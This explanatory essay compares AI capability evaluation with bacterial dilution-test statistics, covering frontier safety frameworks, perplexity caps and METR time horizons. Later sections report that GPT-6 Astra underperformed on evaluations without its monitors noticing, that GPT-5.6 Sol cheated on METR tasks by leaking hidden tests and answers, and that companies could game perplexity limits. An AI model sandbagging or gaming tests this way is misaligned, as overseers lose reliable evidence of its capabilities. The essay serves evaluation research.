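This formula is a complete response curve for a yes/no test. Liteanu and Rica needed steel standards to find the curve for their chromium test, but this curve requires no prior measurements because it follows from how randomly scattered organisms fall into tubes.

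With n tubes of the same volume, the microbiologist inverts the curve:

c = (1/v) × ln(n / number of clear tubes).

Suppose ten tubes each receive 10 ml of water and bacteria grow in seven of them. The formula gives ln(10/3) / 10, or 0.12 organisms per millilitre. This matches the tables in the FDA's *Bacteriological Analytical Manual Appendix 2* (2023), which list 12 per 100 ml with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 24.

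The organisers of the Irish coronavirus comparison counted copies with digital PCR, which uses the same formula but applies it to thousands of tiny portions instead of tubes.

Martini, Boddu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Maximum likelihood estimators for colony-forming units* that colony counts can also be treated as yes/no tests. Neighbouring colonies merge on a crowded plate, so the count is too low. The researchers divide the plate into about 5,000 colony-sized patches and treat each patch as a tube that either showed growth or did not. In one of their simulations, two plates expected to receive an average of 2,000 cells each showed only 1,705 and 1,629 colonies. The formula turns those counts into estimates of about 2,085 and 1,971.

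### Three tubes at three amounts

Testing a single sample volume measures concentration only over a narrow range. With ten tubes of 10 ml, one positive tube indicates 1.1 organisms per 100 ml and nine indicate 23, a range of about a factor of 20. Microbiologists rarely know the concentration that closely beforehand. They therefore test several amounts, usually in tenfold steps, so that at almost any plausible concentration some tubes will show growth and others will not.

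A common design puts 0.1 grams of food in each of three tubes, 0.01 grams in each of three more, and 0.001 grams in each of the last three. Suppose bacteria grow in all three tubes with the largest portions, one tube with a middle portion, and none with the smallest. Microbiologists write this result as 3-1-0.

For any concentration c, the clear-tube formula gives the probability of getting exactly this result. It is the product of one term for each amount:

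P(c) = (1 − exp(−0.1c))³ × 3 (1 − exp(−0.01c)) exp(−0.01c)² × exp(−0.001c)³.

The middle term has a factor of 3 because any one of the three middle tubes could have been the one that grew. Statisticians call P(c), viewed as a function of c, the likelihood. It rises to a peak and then falls as c increases.

| Organisms per gram | 10 | 20 | 43 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 3-1-0 | 6% | 22% | 37% | 19% | 3% |

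The MPN is the concentration at the peak. Setting the slope of the likelihood to zero gives an equation that works for any design:

Σ gⱼmⱼ / (1 − exp(−cmⱼ)) = Σ tⱼmⱼ.

Here mⱼ is the amount of sample in each tube at step j, tⱼ is the number of tubes at that step, and gⱼ is the number that grew. The right-hand side is the total amount of sample in all the tubes, 0.333 grams in this design. No algebra isolates c, so a computer tries values until the two sides agree. For c = 43 the left-hand side is

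0.3 / (1 − exp(−4.3)) + 0.01 / (1 − exp(−0.43)) = 0.3041 + 0.0286 = 0.3327,

which is very close. The exact solution is 42.7, and the FDA table rounds it to 43.

The table's 95% interval runs from 9 to 180 organisms per gram, a factor of 20. Using more tubes narrows the interval, as similar results in the FDA's other tables show.

| Tubes at each amount | Result | Organisms per gram | 95% interval | High end divided by low end |
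|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3-1-0 | 43 | 9 to 180 | 20 |
| 5 | 5-2-0 | 49 | 15 to 150 | 10 |
| 8 | 8-3-0 | 47 | 18 to 120 | 7 |
| 10 | 10-3-1 | 47 | 20 to 100 | 5 |

Much of this uncertainty comes from recording only a yes or no for each tube. At 43 organisms per gram, the nine tubes in the first design would contain about 14 organisms in total. If someone could count those 14 directly, the 95% interval would be roughly 23 to 71 per gram, a factor of three. *Estimation of bacterial densities from dilution series* describes dilution as much less precise than counting, but simpler and usable where counting is impractical.

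The estimates also tend to be too high. Martini and colleagues put the average excess at 20% to 25% with five tubes and a few percent with 50. The FDA leaves its tables uncorrected because the bias almost disappears when microbiologists express concentrations as logarithms, as they usually do. The correction would hardly matter with an interval as wide as 9 to 180.

The choice of volumes matters more. *Note on the choice of sample volume in a bacteriological study of water* follows the advice of the statistician William Cochran, who published a standard treatment of the most probable number (MPN) in 1950. The smallest volume should contain one organism on average at the highest plausible concentration, and the largest should contain one on average at the lowest. For water with between 1 and 1,000 organisms per millilitre, the volumes would run from 0.001 ml to 1 ml. If they also increase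 by a constant ratio, the estimate will be about equally good at any concentration in that range.

### When every tube agrees

If bacteria grow in none of the nine tubes, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the concentration is zero. Zero would be a poor estimate to report, since a few organisms could easily have missed all the tubes. The FDA table instead gives "less than 3.0" per gram, with an upper limit of 9.5 and no lower limit. The lowest estimate from any result with a positive tube is 3.0.

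The upper limit is easy to check. If a sample has 9 organisms per gram, the 0.333 grams tested will contain three on average, and all nine tubes will stay clear 5% of the time. That average matches Currie's figure of 3.00 counts for a measurement with no background, so the nine tubes have a detection limit of about 9 organisms per gram.

If bacteria grow in all nine tubes, the likelihood keeps rising with the concentration and never peaks. The FDA's table gives "greater than 1,100", with a lower limit of 420 and no upper limit. Food with 10,000 organisms per gram and food with 10 million would both produce this result almost every time.

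Adding tubes at the same three amounts barely helps. Using ten tubes at each amount raises the lower limit for an all-positive result only to 1,300. The remedy is to dilute the sample further. With portions ten times smaller, every estimate in the table is ten times larger, so a result of 3-1-0 means 430 organisms per gram and the highest estimate is 11,000.

### What can break the formula

The formula assumes that organisms are scattered at random and separately from one another, but many bacteria grow in chains or clumps. If they always occur in clumps of ten, the estimate is the number of clumps, which is a tenth of the true number of cells. Shaking or a detergent can break up some clumps. The FDA advises laboratories that suspect unbroken chains to report "growth units" instead of individual bacteria.

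It also assumes that one living organism is enough to produce growth in a tube. If growth takes at least two, the likelihood for 3-1-0 peaks at about 117 organisms per gram instead of 43, even though the tube results are the same. This is the same problem as that of the two analysts with different score curves, but here the estimates are in real units.

A laboratory can detect some of these failures from the tube results. If growth takes two organisms, the tubes go from all growing to none growing over a narrower range of dilutions than the formula predicts. Haas and Heller (1988), in *Test of the validity of the Poisson assumption*, based a statistical test on the width of that range. When they applied it to routine tests at Chicago's water intake for coliforms, a group of bacteria that can indicate faecal contamination, the results did not fit the formula.

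Haas and Heller (*On the Poisson assumption for analysis of MPN results*, 1986) had already found that 1,335 coliform analyses from the Jardine water treatment works deviated significantly from the Poisson assumption. They could not tell whether the bacteria were unevenly scattered, whether a single bacterium was not always enough to produce a positive test, or both. This is a serious warning because few real samples are better mixed than water.

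Other failures don't show up in the test results. If each organism has only an even chance of growing in the broth, every tube behaves exactly as if the sample held half as many organisms, and extra tubes or dilutions would not reveal the loss. To find it, the laboratory would have to add a known number of organisms and measure what fraction the test detects, so it would again need a standard.

Something in the food may also suppress growth, which is called a matrix effect. Dilution weakens the suppressor, so bacteria can grow in the smaller portions but not in the largest ones. One of the FDA's examples has five tubes at each of five amounts, from 10 grams down to 0.001 grams, and growth in 4, 5, 4, 5 and 1 of them. The FDA's procedure uses only the last three amounts, which give an estimate of 48 organisms per gram. At that concentration a 10-gram portion would hold about 480 organisms,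 so chance cannot plausibly explain the one 10-gram tube without growth.

The FDA's tables omit the most improbable results, such as 0-0-3. With three tubes at each amount, this result would mean that bacteria grew in all three tubes with the smallest portion of the sample and in none of the others. Even at the concentration that best fits this result, it would occur about once in 27 million tests, so contamination or a mix-up is a far better explanation. The FDA recommends repeating the test if possible.

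Finally, the calculation treats the amount in each tube as exact. Laboratories also use this method to measure how many of a patient's cells carry dormant HIV, and *Quantitation of the latent HIV-1 reservoir from the sequence diversity in viral outgrowth assays* notes that the standard calculation treats the number of cells in each well as exact. Small errors have little effect. Pipetting errors compound from one dilution to the next, but a 5% error in the same direction at each of three steps adds up to only 16%. Martini and colleagues expect such errors to be negligible with properly calibrated equipment.

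### Where the amount comes from

A large error in the dilutions, however, would change the estimate substantially. If each step had diluted the sample fivefold instead of tenfold, 3-1-0 would mean about 26 organisms per gram instead of 43. If the laboratory knew only which portions were larger and which were smaller, the same nine tubes would fit any concentration. To get "43 organisms per gram", the laboratory needs the weights of the portions as well as the tube results. The weights give the unit, and the clear-tube formula uses them to calculate the number.

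Testers can do something similar with an AI model by giving it tasks of increasing difficulty and recording which ones it passes. A model that passes six of ten such tasks ranks above one that passes only the easiest three. To measure the gap between them, testers would need to know how much harder each task is than the one before, and how quickly the chance of passing falls as difficulty rises. If a model passes all ten, the result gives only a minimum for its capability, as it did for the food that clouded all nine tubes, and testers would need harder tasks to find out how far above that minimum the model is.

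## Company safety tests that work as flags

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each name dangerous capabilities in advance and set out what the company will do when a model has one. Before a release, the company tests the model, decides which capability thresholds it has reached, and explains the decisions in a document called a system card or model card.

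Companies mostly describe the thresholds in words. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of a model that can help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy biological or chemical weapons. A 2025 comparison of the frameworks found that companies rarely define their risk indicators numerically. Someone at the company therefore has to judge whether a test score is high enough to meet the threshold.

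### A biology threshold at Anthropic

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". It reaches CB-2 if it can do the work of rare experts, whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It released the companion model, Fable 5.1, with biological safeguards it had used before.

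Such decisions draw on a mixed set of tests. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) covered:

- trials of how much the model helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon
- probing by outside experts, at two levels of danger
- long virology tasks, and virology questions that include images
- questions about bioweapons knowledge
- attempts to get DNA orders past suppliers' screening
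- LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research
- creative biology and short computational biology tasks.

These tests have no common unit. A model can do well on virology questions and badly on computational biology, and adding the two scores would not show whether a novice could make a weapon with its help. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help for which its policy required "ASL-3" safeguards, a stricter set of protections. The evidence did not settle whether the model had this capability, but the company acted as if it did and released the model with those safeguards.

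Some newer tests give finely graded scores. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, for which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI calls this test exploratory. Its score could rise smoothly from one model to the next without showing how close a model is to helping someone make a weapon.

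### A cyber threshold at OpenAI

OpenAI rates models as High or, more seriously, Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI says a model qualifies as Critical if it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help. (A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.) A model also qualifies if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

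OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. It then announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out Critical capabilities. When it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it definitively rated the model Critical, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as its first model to reach that level. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them.

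The definition gives no number for "many" systems. Successes against a browser and an operating system do not by themselves show that a model can attack many hardened systems, so the rating also depends on a judgement about how far those successes generalise.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups many of the safety tests by the threshold they relate to, with separate lists for High and Critical biology. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both models are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology, but only Astra is rated High for AI self-improvement. The cybersecurity ratings do not show how much better GPT-6.2 Astra is at attacks than Sol, or than GPT-6 Astra was in September.

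### What successes and failures show

If a model completes a task, it has at least the capability the task requires. One success is enough to show this, provided the model did not look up the answer or memorise it in training.

A model's failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the capability or the testers may not have brought it out. A failure shows an upper limit on the model's capability only if the testers elicited it about as well as a determined attacker would.

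Refusals can hide what a model is able to do. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the model with different safeguards, including one with none. An early version with its external filters switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. A tester who saw only the updated version would have recorded no successes and learned nothing about the model's capability.

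A model might also fail on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. OpenAI found this in adversarial tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, so it is not evidence that Astra does this unprompted. Still, the finding makes a model's repeated failures less reassuring than repeated negative results from a chemistry laboratory instrument.

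*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats testing mathematically as a way to estimate a lower bound on how dangerous a system is. Testing can then fail because the estimate falls short of the true danger, or because testers notice late that a model has crossed a threshold.

### No successes in 30 attempts

Suppose a model makes 30 attempts at a set of dangerous tasks and fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of 30 failures is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

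p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095.

A model with a success rate above 9.5% would have had less than a 5% chance of failing every time, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate on those tasks is below about 10%. When all n attempts fail, the bound is roughly 3/n. The detection limit for the nine tubes was calculated with the same 3.

| Attempts, all failed | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
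| Highest plausible success rate | 63% | 26% | 9.5% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

A success rate of 9.5% can still be dangerous because an attacker can usually tell whether an exploit worked and try again if it didn't. At that rate, seven attempts would produce at least one success about half the time.

The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is often doubtful. The 30 attempts might be ten tries at each of three tasks. If the model either always or never solves a given task, the repeats add no information, so the testers have only three results. The model might then be able to solve as many as 63% of tasks of that kind.

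Poor elicitation weakens the bound further. If the testers' prompts and tools bring out only half the successes an attacker would get, the attacker's success rate could be as high as 19%. Chemists would call this 50% recovery. AI testers would need models whose true capability they already know to measure recovery.

To conclude that a model is below a threshold, testers also need to know how often a model exactly at the threshold would succeed on these tasks. If it would succeed 10% of the time, it would fail all 30 attempts only 4% of the time, so 30 failures are good evidence that the tested model is below the threshold. But 30 failures would be almost no evidence if a model at the threshold would succeed only 1% of the time, because it would then fail all 30 attempts 74% of the time. This success rate is one point on the test's response curve, and for most capability tests nobody knows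 it.

Even a reliable negative result doesn't show how far a model is from the threshold. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail 30 in a row 97% of the time, and one that succeeds once in a billion will fail all 30 almost every time. The test can't distinguish the two, although a modest improvement might take the first model over the threshold and leave the second far below it.

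### Safety buffers

Companies can allow for this uncertainty by setting an alarm below the level that worries them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the April 2026 version of the company's framework, which is built around Critical Capability Levels. A model at one of these levels may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. Google DeepMind also sets a lower alert threshold to give earlier warning. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber capabilities but not the critical level.

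This is an improvement because it gives three possible results instead of two. The gap between the alert and the critical level has to cover any progress between one round of testing and the next, any capability that the testers failed to elicit, and the noise in the test. If models gained 2 points on some capability scale between tests, elicitation missed up to 3 points, and noise accounted for 1, a buffer of 6 points would be enough. A chemist who sets a cut-off below a legal limit for lead knows the margin in milligrams, but without a capability scale nobody can add up the three quantities, so the width of the buffer is a guess.

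Anthropic has also concluded that a new model is below a threshold by comparing it with an older one. Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research because the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This inference doesn't require a scale of capability. It holds if scores rise with capability, the testers elicited both models equally well, and Mythos 5 is below the threshold. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 5, starting from the finding that it was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had already judged to be very low (*System Card*, 2026).

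The method uses the older model as a reference, much as a chemist uses a standard of known concentration, but the older model's true capability is only estimated by judgement. The method also stops working when the new model is the most capable yet, which is when ruling out a dangerous capability matters most.

### The case for flags

A good argument for flags is that the company's decision is often binary too, since it either adds stronger safeguards or does not. Suppose the harm from releasing a dangerous model without them would be 100 times the cost of the safeguards. The company should then add them whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. It only needs to know whether that chance is above 1%, not exactly how capable the model is.

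A company can also be cautious instead of measuring how much of a capability a model has, by adding safeguards as soon as it can't rule the capability out. If the safeguards are strong enough for a model far beyond the threshold, the company will be protected without knowing how far over the threshold its model is.

False precision also causes problems. If a company reported that a model scored 6.8 on a danger scale with a limit of 7, the model would seem safe even if the score could be off by three points in either direction. Developers under pressure to release the model would also have a number to aim for. Experts who give a yes-or-no judgment can consider a worrying result that no score captures.

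But many cyber capabilities are useful to defenders as well as attackers, and companies have to weigh those benefits too, as Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out. Adding unneeded safeguards out of caution may keep defenders from finding flaws before attackers do. And once a model has passed the highest threshold, the flag can't help the company decide how strong its safeguards should be.

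METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2024 for a continuous, evenly spaced metric in place of a single indicator. A continuous metric would show a model approaching a threshold, and even spacing would make it possible to extrapolate the trend. If a company's models had gained 5 points every six months and the latest was 10 points short of the threshold, the company could expect to have about a year to prepare. A yes-or-no flag would stay at "no" until it switched to "yes", without showing how close the model was. A cautious flag may be enough for a single release decision, but safeguards take time to build, and planning them requires some idea of how far away the threshold is and how fast models are approaching it.

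### Limiting AI by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They suggested perplexity, which is continuous and precise, as the shared measure and called it their "closest approximation of model IQ" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They did not say where the first limit should be. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, eight days earlier.

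Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To score the model, researchers give it text that it has not seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p).

Researchers also call this quantity the pretraining loss, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and 0.76 means about 47%. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists several of the figures that OpenAI released.

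| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| about 0.76 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| about 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative capabilities expected |

Perplexity avoids some problems of capability tests. It gives a number for every model, and reaching the top of the scale is harder than passing every task in a test. It also depends much less on elicitation. For example, letting a model reason step by step before it answers does not improve its perplexity.

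Nobody has established how perplexity relates to danger. Perplexity fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would be the same size, but there is no reason to think it would add the same amount of danger. Pachocki expects important new capabilities in the next range but admits he does not know what they will be. A chemist would have a similar problem with a sample that measured far beyond the strongest calibration standard.

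Models with the same perplexity can also differ greatly in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for good results, and perplexity does not reflect that gain. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also differed little in pretraining, despite being released almost three years apart.

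So a fixed perplexity limit would allow more capability each year. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this increase using reasoning models that anyone can download. At a given perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as the scores of the best of these models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If this holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The relationship between perplexity and capability would also change quickly, so it would need frequent recalibration.

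Companies' scores are not directly comparable either. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a total log-probability of −100. If one splits the passage into 110 tokens and the other into 140, their log-perplexities are 0.91 and 0.71. Companies could easily fix this by using the same text and dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, much as a common standard removed most of the disagreement between coronavirus tests.

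Cheating would be harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than no limit, though worse than other ways to slow development.

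Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and praised loss as a research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan argued that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious for calibration, because if companies responded to a cap by putting more effort into later training, the cap would change how much capability a given perplexity represents.

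Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Researchers could test monitors on models of known perplexity to see how perplexity relates to how well the monitors work. They would have to repeat the work as training methods changed and would still need separate tests of what the models could do.

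## METR's time horizon: capability in units of human working time

METR built a scale that expresses a model's capability as an amount of human working time. Unlike perplexity, this translates into what the model can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and tests which of those tasks the model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time.

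GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's is about 2 hours and 17 minutes, or about 34 times as long. A yes-or-no test of programming would give the same result for both models, because both can write working code.

### From passes and failures to hours

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method that METR used for most of 2026. The method uses 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result, so no one has to judge whether an answer is good enough.

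METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, gives them the same instructions and generally the same tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from the successful attempts. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as a 2-hour task.

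METR then connects the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it work in many steps. Staff adjust this setup on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six separate times on each real task. Each run either passes or fails.

The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t).

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when p is 50%. A more capable model has a larger a, and b shows how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. Setting the left-hand side to zero gives

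50% horizon = 2^(a/b).

If a hypothetical model has a = 4 and b = 0.6, with t in minutes, its 50% horizon is 2^6.67, or about 102 minutes. At the 80% horizon, the log-odds are ln(4), or 1.39, so log₂(t) is (4 − 1.39)/0.6 = 4.36 and t is about 20 minutes.

| Human time | 1 min | 10 min | 20 min | 1 hour | 102 min | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 98% | 88% | 80% | 61% | 50% | 32% | 13% |

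This model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. It fails one in five tasks that take a person 20 minutes, but still completes one in eight that take two working days. Its 99% horizon would be 30 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

A horizon of 102 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on its own. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

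Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model ran the same task several times, the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates that the fitted curve predicts, this would have happened in only about 60% of cases. Extra runs therefore add much less information than extra tasks, just as ten runs of each of three dangerous tasks may amount to three results.

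### Human time as the standard

Human time serves the same purpose here as the weight of each portion did in the bacteria test. METR's tasks are standards of difficulty, each with a value in minutes, and the fitted curve converts a model's passes and failures into the same unit.

METR's method is weaker than the bacteriologist's in two ways. METR assumes an S-shaped curve, which happens to fit fairly well, whereas the bacteriologist's response curve follows from the random scatter of organisms. The human times for METR's tasks are also much less certain than the weight of a portion of food, because two competent programmers can easily differ by a factor of two on the same job, yet METR's curve treats these times as exact.

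For 29% of the tasks, the human time is an expert's estimate rather than a measurement, because METR could not time people on them or too few people succeeded. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that such estimates are more common among the long tasks, which matter most for recent models.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results, which widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by a modest 14%. A systematic error would matter much more. If the people METR timed were all faster or slower than typical professionals by about as much as one person usually differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 10-hour horizon could then really be 4.3 hours or 23 hours.

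METR averages only the times of successful attempts, which introduces a further bias, because someone who gives up after six hours has also shown that the task is hard. Taking failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR points to a bias in the other direction as well, because its test-takers are new to each task and probably need longer than an expert who already knows the project. METR therefore compares a 2-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

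The growth rate of time horizons is much more reliable than their level. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. This is because if every human completion time were twice as long, every model's horizon would also be twice as long, and the doubling time would stay the same.

Only an error that changes with the length of the task can distort the trend. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, though ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Suppose horizons rose from 1 hour to 8 hours in a year, doubling three times, or once every four months. If a typical professional would have needed 16 hours for the "8-hour" tasks, horizons really doubled four times, or once every three months.

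### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps in capability

METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, where going from 3 minutes to 30 looks as big as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Whether these are equal gains in capability depends on how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a person. In METR's formula, difficulty rises by the same amount with every doubling of human time.

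In an October 2026 reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. As a baseline, they used METR's curve with the same slope b for all models, because this predicts results better than a separate slope for each. They built two alternatives. Model 1 replaces log₂(t) with a curve that can bend but never fall, and fits one such curve to all 26 AI models at once. Model 2 also gives each task its own difficulty, so that two 20-minute tasks can differ, and allows for similarities between related tasks and between repeated runs. It is a form of item response theory, which estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers.

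A more flexible curve always matches the data it was fitted to at least as well, so the fair test is how well it predicts data left out of the fitting. METR's tasks fall into 79 families of related problems. Nguyen and Fithian divided the families into five groups, fitted each statistical model on four of them, and predicted the successes and failures in the fifth. They repeated this until each group had been left out once. Keeping each family in one group matters because a model could otherwise look good by predicting one task from a nearly identical one.

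Both alternatives beat the baseline on all 12 accuracy measures. The measures overlap heavily, so this is weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be, and for most individual models the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The gain came mostly from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

The reason is that, in the fitted curve, difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises almost in a straight line elsewhere. A model that can do 3-minute tasks is therefore already close to doing 30-minute ones, while the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, takes a much larger improvement.

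In an invented example, difficulty rises by one step per doubling of human time, except in a flat stretch from 3 to 30 minutes, where it rises by only a tenth of a step per doubling. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes would then take a third of a step of improvement, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours would take 3.3 steps. Misjudging the model's ability by a tenth of a step would change its estimated horizon by about 7% on the steep part, but would double or halve it on the flat part. Estimates have the same problem wherever a response curve levels off.

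Nguyen and Fithian's new curve gave substantially different horizons for six GPT-4-era models, and some of these estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The old and new fits are nearly the same for the strongest models, so the new curve changes the earlier part of the trend more than the latest estimates.

Model 2 also estimates each AI model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After stretching and shifting, these abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Model 2's own horizons do. So METR's chart may show ability well but have a slightly wrong axis label. But I don't think this fully justifies the idea of even steps.

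Equal steps in ability multiply the odds of success on any given task by the same factor, but they don't necessarily add the same amount of usefulness or danger.

### Too few long tasks

The scale also works only over a limited range, and the best models reached the top of it in the first half of 2026. METR (2026) had tried to stay ahead of them in January by enlarging the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increasing the number that take people 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31.

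A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with a horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally and described the task suite as nearly saturated.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. If a model solves three of the five, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be from 15% to 95%, so five tasks are barely enough to tell whether the rate is above or below 50%. METR noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

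By June, even a quick upper limit on a model's capabilities had become hard to set. METR (2026) tried to set one for Claude Mythos 5 by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but the results gave only a lower limit.

The obvious remedy is longer tasks, but four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of professional time, and some of those attempts will fail. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty is not guaranteed to keep rising linearly with human time beyond the present range, and the curve could flatten again.

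Cotra gives a reason why a model's time horizon might rise sharply after a small gain in ability. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before, but a team can divide much of a month-long software project into smaller jobs. METR already does not count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task. If most month-long projects are similarly bundles of week-long tasks, a model that reliably handles the week-long ones might soon manage projects of almost any length.

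Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well could itself be a two-month task. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested instead measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team needs.

### When a model cheats

A pass shows capability only if the model did the task, and METR could not assume this of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment, or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic scaffold.

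The horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
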